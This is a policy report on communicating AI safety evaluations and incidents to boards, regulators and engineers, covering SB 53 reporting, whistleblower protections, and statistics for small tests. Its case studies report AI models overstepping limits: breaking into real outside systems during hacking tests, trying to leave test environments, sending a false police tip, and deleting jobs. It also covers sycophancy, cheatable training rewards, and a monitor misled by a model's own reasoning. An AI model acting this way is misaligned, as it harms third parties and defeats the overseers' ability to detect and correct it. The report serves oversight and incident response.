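*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Developers know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

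According to the Carnegie report, how incident reports are sorted is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The report also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organisations that can test models. Since working on the report, one author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report affects all three organisations, so these contributors have useful connections but also possible conflicts of interest.

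The volume of reports could grow quickly if California widens its definition. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models by 30 September. If six developers each sent the state 100 notices a year, it would receive 600, of which perhaps 12 would be urgent. A sorting rule that catches 90% of the urgent notices and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag about 70. Only about 11 of those would be urgent, and the rule would miss one urgent notice. Officials who find that five in six flagged notices are not urgent may start to read them less carefully, as people do with other false alarms.

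An official should therefore start with incidents that are still going on, then those in which another organisation has the same flaw and could fix it, rather than ranking reports by severity alone. A serious incident that is over and affects nobody else can wait a day, but a minor one may deserve attention if it is the fifth of its kind from different companies, a pattern that only the regulator is in a position to notice.

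Both states can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but neither law lists other developers as recipients. If a report describes a flaw that several companies share, officials will need a way to warn the others without revealing the reporting company's secrets. From 2027, California will also publish anonymous, combined figures on incidents each year. These may show that incidents are becoming more common, but not whose models are responsible.

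### When to give notice before the facts are complete

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic described the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers other unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

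Neither state law would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the tip did not deceive Anthropic. OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered it either, since anyone can send a tip without getting past a security control. But a false tip about a murder can waste detectives' time or lead them to suspect an innocent person, so the police had more reason to want prompt notice than any state AI office.

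A shorter legal deadline does little about slow detection, because the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident. If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident, California's 15-day limit allows a total delay of 75 days, and New York's 72-hour limit would reduce this to 63. If better monitoring found the incident within a week, the total delay allowed under California's limit would be at most 22 days. Regulators should therefore ask for the date of the incident as well as the date of discovery, and look into long gaps between them.

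A developer that notices an incident may want to understand the cause before telling anyone. Early accounts are often wrong, and correcting them makes the developer look careless or dishonest. A developer that reports everything it suspects will also overwhelm officials with trivial cases.

A reasonable rule is that a developer should notify a recipient as soon as the recipient could usefully act on what the developer already knows. The Philadelphia police needed to know the date and text of the tip, and that an AI model had sent it. They could then have discarded the tip and checked whether anyone had acted on it. Finding out why the model sent it might take weeks, but would not change what the police should do. Waiting a few days for better information does less harm when the recipient can't do anything yet.

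The wording of a deadline also affects when it starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, so a developer could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation ends. New York's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states let developers amend a report later. The EU Code goes further and calls for several reports. The first is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

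Staged reports work only if regulators, like boards, don't treat every correction as a sign of dishonesty.

### What developers may choose to share

Outside these duties, a government depends on what companies are willing to tell it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. It would do so where this helps the development of safe AI, and might share test results and plans for safeguards.

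Google DeepMind itself judges whether those conditions are met. If it decides that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, the framework gives it no reason to tell anyone in government that a model has passed the threshold. An outside opinion may be most useful at that point, since the safeguards might be weaker than the company thinks.

A company can also stop sharing its models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models. British officials can't compel a company to take part, so they had to rely on Anthropic's published results or another government's results.

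The US government has been no more open about its own reviews. Ruberry also reports concern that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework. Keeping the exact test questions secret can be justified, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But if the government also withholds the topics, the pass marks and the consequences of failing, outsiders can't tell what its approval means. A British official who hears that a model passed a US review, for example, can't tell whether the tests covered the danger that worries Britain.

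Companies have reasons to cooperate without a law. Discussing the voluntary White House accord, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said it was in the company's own interest for people to feel that it builds its models safely. That gives a developer a reason to share reassuring results, but much less reason to share a worrying one just before a launch, so governments need to make some reports compulsory.

### What staff can tell the authorities

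Employees can tell a regulator what their company has left out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers every quarter. A report that accuses a director or officer isn't shared with that person. The channel gives the board another way to learn of bad news that doesn't depend on a tester's manager.

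If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This strong protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem in another team's work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill, although they do some of the testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how such late changes weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

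External evaluators are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients either. Whatever the facts of OpenAI's October dismissals, an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR has less protection under SB 53 than one who takes it to the attorney general. California could add evaluators engaged by the developer to the list, provided they keep commercial secrets confidential.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

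### What a regulator needs that a board does not

A board usually has to decide about one company's model. A regulator sees reports from several companies and has to know which one needs attention, so the reports must be comparable. Suppose that one developer reports that its model succeeds at 20% of hacking tasks, and another reports 60%. The second model looks three times as capable. But the first figure may be for a single attempt, while the second counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard, a model with a 20% success rate would solve about 67% of tasks in five attempts:

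1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The first model is therefore slightly more capable. A regulator can prevent this confusion by requiring every developer to report a few measurements in the same way, alongside anything else it considers important. For research automation, Delaney and colleagues suggest figures such as the share of coding tasks a model can complete in the company's own codebase. Companies may start to train for these measurements, so the regulator should replace them regularly and have developers report both the old and new ones for a period.

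A regulator may also have to prove in court who knew what, and when, so it needs more detail than a board paper's "we were slow to notice the problem". For example, whether the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable may depend on what OpenAI's staff concluded from the earlier incident in which models coordinated exploits during training. The record should give the exact model version, the date of each test, who received the result and what they did next. It should also include the wording of the relevant threshold on the test date, in case the company later changes it.

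Such a record should keep observations apart from interpretations. A court can check the logs to see whether an agent sent 40 requests to an outside server between 2:10 and 2:25, but experts may dispute whether the agent "tried to escape". A careful record can also protect the developer, since it may show that staff acted reasonably on what they knew at the time.

Finally, the developer needs to tell the regulator what it doesn't know. Directors can ask the testers, but an official who reads that a model contacted one website may assume the developer has checked for others. The official may also have the missing information, for instance because another company has reported the same behaviour. A first notice could read: "On 8 May we found that a model in testing had sent a false report through your website on 1 May. Please disregard it; the text is attached. We have cut off the model's internet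 access. We do not yet know why it sent the report or whether it sent others. We are searching our logs back to 1 March and will tell you by 15 May what we find."

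## What do engineers need in order to fix a problem?

Engineers can often fix a system before a board meets or a regulator reads a notice. But they receive far more warnings than directors or officials do, because many come from automated tools.

### Warnings that programmers ignore

A static analysis tool reads program code without running it and flags lines that look like mistakes. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* All of them thought the tools were useful, but false alarms and badly presented warnings discouraged them from using them. Nineteen said that many tools gave too little information to tell what the problem was, why it mattered and what to do differently.

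In 2009 Google asked hundreds of its engineers to review the warnings from a static analysis tool. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), the engineers reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed reports on 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the flaws were real but not important enough to fix.

Google now judges a code-checking tool by what programmers do with its warnings. If a programmer sees a warning and takes no useful action, Google counts it as an "effective false positive", even if the warning was correct but the programmer didn't understand it. For a check to appear during code review, when colleagues examine a change before it joins the shared code, fewer than 10% of the check's warnings can be effective false positives.

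The timing of a warning matters too. Google's programmers considered 74% of the problems real when the warning appeared as they were building their program, but only 21% when it concerned code already in the shared codebase. Part of that difference may be because older code has already survived testing. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) describe a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. Developers fixed almost none of the problems when a tool ran overnight and gave them a list, but over 70% when the same analysis commented on a change they were still working on.

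Engineers are more likely to act on a finding if it appears in their task tracker while they are still working on the relevant part of the product than if it appears on page 140 of a system card.

Google's 10% limit would be too strict for the most dangerous problems. By the cost-loss rule, a warning that a model has escaped its test environment is worth checking even if nine in ten such warnings are false. But it is hard to keep people willing to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged flawed training tasks. Reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter criteria alone would give reviewers more work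 without giving them more reason to trust the flags.

### Experts disagree about severity

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to help decide what to fix first. An analyst answers questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can use it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score.

If two analysts disagree on one scoring question, their answers can lead to different deadlines for the same fix. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that lets an attacker take full control of a system over a network, without a password or any action by the victim, scores 9.8, or "critical". If the victim first has to act, such as by opening a file, the score falls to 8.8, or "high". A 2019 US directive gave federal agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw in a system connected to the internet and 30 days to fix a high one.

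Such disagreements are common. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 of these users, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than before.

AI evaluators have no equivalent scale in general use, and a new one would probably have the same problem. They can still explain a rating by reporting what access and how much skill the user needed, and what harm could follow. An engineer who disagrees with a "high" rating can then see which of these judgments to dispute.

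### When testers only have a feeling

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update did well on the company's standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the favourable ones. The company launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

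The favourable ratings were weaker evidence than they looked. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the update was too flattering, and that testers were three times as likely to feel uneasy if it was. Their unease would raise the chance to 25%:

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 0.25

Good user ratings should lower the 25% chance that the model is flattering users only if a flattering model is less likely to get them than a sound one. People tend to enjoy flattery, so both models may be equally likely to get good ratings, in which case the chance stays at 25%. Before managers let a metric outweigh a tester's doubt, they should ask whether the suspected fault would have lowered that metric.

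A tester can make a vague doubt easier to act on by saving the exchanges that caused it and describing what other people should see if the doubt is justified. For GPT-4o, a colleague could then have written 100 prompts in which the user was plainly wrong and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. If the count had risen from 10 to 30, the testers would have had their own measurement to support their doubt.

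OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good. A rule like this needs a limit, because some testers may be uneasy about every new model. One solution is to let a written objection delay the launch for a few days while someone tests the concern.

A test score may be too imprecise for engineers to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so it could have been due to chance. Staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. Anthropic could have repeated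 the tests before choosing.

### An open connection that nobody noticed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Irregular, the security laboratory that also tested Astra, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

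Several checks could have revealed this.

| Check | Why it didn't reveal the open connection |
|---|---|
| Testing the connection beforehand | Neither company had carefully checked every route to the internet |
| Watching the tests live | Anthropic did this for some high-risk tests, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Reading what the models wrote | The models often described the real systems as part of the exercise |
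| Hearing from the organisations affected | The two that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing |

Anthropic had in effect relied on a single safeguard, the configuration of the environment, and the sentence in the prompt made it look as if someone had checked that configuration.

A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred. When Anthropic later tested a newer version of its monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If a run had 1,000 actions and each had an independent 0.2% chance of being monitored, the chance of at least one flag would be about 2% with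 the reasoning and 63% without it.

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, the Hugging Face break-in. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, says that the review began two days after that disclosure and that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. The letter also says there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

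### How the search widened

Anthropic moved quickly once it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. Irregular was still investigating when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure.

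The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed some of them. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

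Checking that the search finds the four known incidents is useful, but four is a small number. A search that finds all four could still miss up to about 53% of such incidents, by the same reasoning that sets an upper limit on the success rate after 30 failures. Engineers could get a better estimate by planting a few dozen realistic examples among the transcripts before searching.

### A diagnosis that changed

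Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation because they had been told so in the prompt. It found some encouragement in the newest of the three models, which stopped on its own when it realised its target was real.

Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was made clearer that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic now blames the open connection and two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish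 a task.

An engineer with only the July account would have closed the connection and corrected the prompt. Both repairs were necessary, but they would not have changed how the models behaved. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models that it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to the blog commentary, models took unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

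The July account was still worth publishing quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that it was mistaken to make strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had paused its cyber tests and resumed them with new protections. A monitor now looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

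Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the tests continuously. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for others. Prompts should give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the environment is wrongly configured and the claim would be false.

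Anthropic had already taken a similar approach to its training tasks. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each repaired task had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

Until April 2026, a single setting left a gap in Anthropic's biological filters. The Next Web reports that a flag meant only for internal use switched off the filters for about 50,000 contractors, who exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The same flag switched off the log of what the filters would have caught, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious conversations.

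Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and its own teams had written on these platforms during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own staff. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

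The missing log entries were a clue, because the later review flagged between three and four transcripts a day on average, and a working log should rarely have stayed empty for long. That average is only a guide, since the exercises may have produced many flags at once and the original filters may have been less sensitive, but an alert for "no flags this week" could still have prompted someone to look. A simpler check is to configure the filter to block a harmless phrase, send that phrase through every route each day, and alert an engineer if an answer comes back.

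The repair also affected people outside the engineering team. Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms in its February risk report, and has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Engineers who find that a safeguard was off should tell the people who relied on it, so that those people can correct their earlier claims.

### What a usable finding contains

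Here is how a finding about the filter gap might have read if someone had noticed it early. The owner, dates and test results are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions to reproduce it | "Send the attached test phrase through the contractor platform with the internal-use flag on" |
| How often it occurs | "In 50 of 50 attempts; in 0 of 50 with the flag off" |
| The safeguard that failed | "The biological filter did not run, and neither did its log" |
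| Owner | "The head of the contractor platform, with the filter team's help" |
| Deadline | "Suspend open-ended conversations today; repair the flag by Friday" |
| Test of the repair | "The phrase is blocked and logged on every route, every day for two weeks" |

An engineer who doesn't know the conditions under which a problem occurred may be unable to reproduce it and close the report as a false alarm. The report should include the model version, the full prompt, the tools available and the safeguards that were active. Sometimes this information is unavailable. The blog commentary describes an AI agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nobody was logging its actions.

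The frequency tells engineers how much testing the repair needs. If a fault appears in 8% of runs, 20 clean runs after a repair prove little, because they would occur 19% of the time even if the repair had done nothing:

0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19

It takes 36 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A few runs on each route are enough for a fault that occurs every time, like the filter gap.

Naming one owner is especially important when two organisations share a system, as Irregular and Anthropic did. Anthropic has since said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which makes clear who has to act. The deadline may need two parts, as in the example, because engineers can usually limit the harm sooner than they can find its cause.

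A fix that passes its test may work only for the case engineers tested, as OpenAI found when its models rebuilt the channel they had used to coordinate. When Anthropic tried a filter that blocked Mythos 5's harmful actions partway through, the model often attempted similar ones.

Anthropic's simulations of the summer's incidents show how much a result can depend on the case chosen. The figures are the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

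| Simulation | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the test environment during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An engineer who tested Mythos 5 only on the Hugging Face simulation would have found nothing wrong, and one who tested Mythos 5.1 only on leaving the environment would have thought the problem was fixed. The exact rates should be treated with caution, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. But the differences between the rows are a good reason to test a fix on several variants, including some that the engineers who made the fix have never seen.

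A repair that passes every variant may still leave the model's ability unchanged. Closing a connection doesn't make a model worse at hacking, and a filter doesn't remove the model's knowledge of biology. In October Anthropic disclosed further, much less severe cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. Sealing one test environment doesn't prevent such cases. When engineers close a finding, they should record what the model can still do and who can still use it without the safeguard: "The filter now covers the contractor platform. The model can still answer these questions, and two internal teams use a version without the filter."

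## How would one result be written for all three audiences?

The result, company, dates and costs in this example are invented. A company tests its new model's hacking ability on 20 simulated corporate networks, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model has ten hours to take control of each network, and it succeeds on 8 of the 20. The company's previous model succeeded on 3. Under the company's policy, a model that succeeds on 10 has reached a capability threshold and must have stronger safeguards.

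The testers then give the model a second attempt at the 12 networks it failed, with 30 hours for each. It completes 2 of them, which brings its total to 10. The policy doesn't set a time limit. The company plans to release the model in two weeks, on 16 June.

### "Below threshold, risk low"

Suppose a manager reports this result as "Below threshold, risk low". "Below threshold" is true only of the ten-hour test, and a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after ten hours. The summary also leaves out how close the score was to the threshold and how much higher it was than the previous model's.

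Chance matters too, because 20 networks are a small sample. The threshold stands for a 50% success rate on networks like these. A model that really had that rate would still complete 8 or fewer about 25% of the time. The Wilson method gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a measured rate *p* in *n* attempts, the 95% range is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

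With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 20, this is 0.416 ± 0.197, or about 22% to 61%, which includes 50%.

The simpler textbook formula can fail badly on small tests, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. If a model failed on all 20 networks, that formula would give a range from 0% to 0%, as if the testers were certain. The Wilson range would be 0% to 16%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real test results, and also recommends the Wilson method for pass-or-fail tests.

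The new model is probably more capable than the previous one. If the two were equally capable, a gap this large in the new one's favour would still occur about 8% of the time. The extra 2 networks don't prove that more time helped. Even if time made no difference, a model with a 10% chance of completing each failed network on a new attempt would complete at least 2 of the 12 about 34% of the time. Whether the gain came from more time or from another attempt hardly matters for the threshold, because an attacker can have both.

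The test doesn't support the conclusion "risk low". The testers measured the model's ability without safeguards, so the result can't show how well the safeguards would work.

### The facts that every reader gets

Many people may need to know about the same result. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's policy commits it to sharing evaluation results with government, staff and the board, and summaries with the public. If a different person wrote each version from memory, the versions would soon disagree. The test team can prevent this by first writing one paragraph that goes into every version word for word:

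> We treat the model as having reached our threshold for hacking ability, which is 10 of 20 simulated networks. With its cyber safeguards off, it completed 8 in ten hours each. The previous model completed 3. In a second, 30-hour attempt at the 12 networks it had failed, it completed 2 more, for a total of 10. Our policy does not set a time limit. The sample is small, so the ten-hour success rate on similar networks could plausibly be from 22% to 61%. Nobody was defending the networks, so the score may overstate the danger to a company with a security team. Better tools could raise the score. We have not yet tested our stronger safeguards on this model.

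The first sentence is a judgement, because someone could argue that the policy meant the ten-hour test and so the model fell short. The testers chose the stricter reading because the burden of stronger safeguards is much smaller than the harm from a wave of successful attacks. To avoid the same argument next time, the company should add a time limit to the policy before it tests another model.

The rating is a short sentence instead of "high" or "low", because readers take such words to mean different things.

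### Do the versions have to agree?

Advice on warnings nearly always calls for consistency, but Castle Williams and Gina Eosco point out in *Is a Consistent Message Achievable* that there is no systematic evidence, from research or practice, of whether, when and where consistency matters. Several experiments on weather forecasts and warnings have tested parts of the question.

In November 2017, four Swiss weather services warned of heavy rain around Lake Lugano. The national service issued a yellow warning for up to 70 mm in 24 hours, and a private company issued a purple one for more than 100 mm. About 50 mm fell. *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020) describes an experiment based on this episode, with 1,195 people in the final analysis. They imagined they had planned a birthday picnic by the lake, then saw two rain warnings. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

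| The two warnings | Would cancel the picnic | Would look for more information |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Differed in severity | 3.78 | 3.39 |
| Differed in colours and categories | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Differed in both | 3.56 | 3.63 |

People who saw conflicting warnings were less inclined to cancel and more inclined to keep searching, which takes time. The effects were small, and warnings that differed only in severity had no statistically significant effect.

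*Should Severe Weather Graphics Wear a Uniform* (Williams, 2020) reports two experiments in which 1,504 American students saw maps of storm risk. When two maps used different colours, students felt less certain and wanted more information. When the second map put them in a lower risk category, they thought a storm was less likely to affect them. Neither difference changed their intentions to prepare or take shelter. Williams concludes that forecasters can vary the layout of a map but should keep the same risk categories and colours.

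Sources can disagree without losing much trust. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn had 349 students use forecasts from two sources to decide whether schools should close for snow. On a scale from 1 to 6, students' average trust was 3.51 when a forecast was right and 2.40 when it was wrong. Whether the two sources agreed made no significant difference to trust overall, though disagreement made students more cautious.

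A source that changes its forecast may lose a little trust. In an experiment in Burgeno and Joslyn's *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, a revision lowered average trust from 3.21 to 3.07, while an error lowered it from 3.35 to 2.93. Revisions increased trust in their *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (2023), which used more realistic forecasts. A company should therefore never keep an outdated figure just to make its documents match, and should correct every version on the same day. Every version should also include any outside evaluator's disagreement with the rating.

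These studies mostly tested disagreement between separate forecasters, or changes over time. A developer that gives its board and a regulator different ratings on the same day has less excuse, and readers who compare the two may suspect dishonesty. This could happen even if both figures were accurate, if the board read "8 of 20, below threshold" and the regulator read "10 of 20, threshold reached".

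Different readers can still receive different instructions. Williams describes a 2013 tornado near El Reno, Oklahoma, during which some people were advised to shelter where they were and others were told to leave if they couldn't shelter underground. Anyone who saw both messages would have faced a conflict, because one person can't do both. Asking a board to choose a release date and engineers to test a filter creates no such conflict.

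A British finding from December 2026 appeared in two such forms. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the technical result. With their cyber safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, while an earlier model failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A hospital's IT manager can act on that advice without knowing how many runs there were.

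### The board paper

> We ask the board to decide on 9 June whether to release the model to all customers on 16 June.
>
> *(Shared paragraph)*
>
> We recommend releasing it on 16 June if the stronger safeguards pass their test by 12 June. If they fail, we would release it only to approved security firms, which would delay about $4 million of revenue. A larger test could show whether the model is below the threshold, but it would need about 100 networks and take three months. The head of cyber testing would start with the approved firms even if the safeguards pass, because the safeguards are new. If the board does not decide, the model stays with its current testers.

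The figure of 100 networks comes from the Wilson method. If the model kept completing 40% of the networks, the range would exclude 50% only when

0.1 > 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or *n* > 96.

Without this figure, a director might ask for two more weeks of testing, which would settle nothing.

The evidence for this version is mostly indirect. Research on households supports including an action and a deadline, and experiments with students support giving a recommendation together with the uncertainty. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues, from research about experts and laypeople, that technical results without context can make it harder for leaders to know what to do, and that leaders often need a simple "gist" they can act on. Putting the question first is a judgement. The recommendation is also a judgement, and another team could reasonably side with the head of testing.

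### The regulator's notice

> 3 June
>
> This is a test result. We know of no incident, and we are not asking you to act now.
>
> *(Shared paragraph)*
>
> We tested version 4.1 from 20 to 31 May. The model attempted each network once, then made a second attempt at those it had failed. On 31 May our policy's threshold was "at least 10 of the 20 test networks". Staff have used the model since 10 May. Since 2 June, only the test team has been able to leave it running unattended. We will tell you by 12 June whether the stronger safeguards passed their test and whether the release date has changed. You may have the full logs and test the model yourselves.

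The notice includes the number of attempts so that officials can compare the result with another company's. This reason is a matter of arithmetic and needs no experiment to support it. There is much less evidence about how officials read such notices. The opening lines state that this isn't an emergency, but those lines could also make the notice sound like reassurance, so a pilot should check how officials understand them.

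Sending the notice now is also a judgement call, because neither California nor New York requires early notice of a test result. The company gives up some privacy so that officials can ask questions while it can still change the release.

### The engineering finding

> The head of cyber safeguards is responsible for this work. Today, stop everyone outside the test team from leaving the model running unattended. Install and test the stronger filter by 12 June.
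>
> *(Shared paragraph)*
>
> The prompts, tool settings and logs for version 4.1 are attached. The model completed the two extra networks after 14 and 22 hours. Both times it used notes saved in an earlier session, so a filter that reads each session separately may miss the attack. Run the ten completed networks five times each with the filter on. The filter passes if it stops all 50 runs. Report any failure the same day.

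The extra time that made the threshold judgement difficult is a useful detail for engineers because it suggests where the filter might fail, but a director doesn't need it.

Studies at Google and Facebook provide good support for sending the finding while engineers are still working on the release, although they concerned ordinary software flaws. The pass mark is a judgement. By the rule of three, a filter that stops all 50 runs could still miss about 6% of attacks, or more because the runs cover only ten networks. The immediate restriction is also a judgement, but it inconveniences only a few staff for ten days at most.

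Once engineers impose that restriction, the regulator's notice has to include it. Whoever maintains the shared paragraph should therefore keep a list of the actions in each version and update it when an action changes.

### What readers already believe

Writers are poor judges of whether readers will understand them. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff point out in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023) that people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ. A tester who has spent a month on the 20 networks may not realise that a director has never heard of a simulated network.

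*Risk Communication*, by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, sets out the mental-models method, which starts with what readers already believe. Its main rule is to tell people what they need to know but don't yet know. The method has five steps, which a company could apply to hacking results long before it has a real result to report.

1. Experts draw a diagram of what affects the risk. Here it would link the attacker's skill, the model's ability, the safeguards and the victim's defences to the damage.
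2. Interviewers ask a few intended readers open questions, such as "What would have to happen between this test and a break-in at a hospital?"
3. A questionnaire to more readers shows which gaps and mistakes are common.
4. The writers draft a message that deals with those.
5. They test it on readers, revise it and test it again.

The interviews come before the questionnaire because writers can't ask about a mistake they haven't thought of. A director might assume, for instance, that reaching a threshold automatically stops a release. With a board of nine people, the company could skip the questionnaire and interview everyone.

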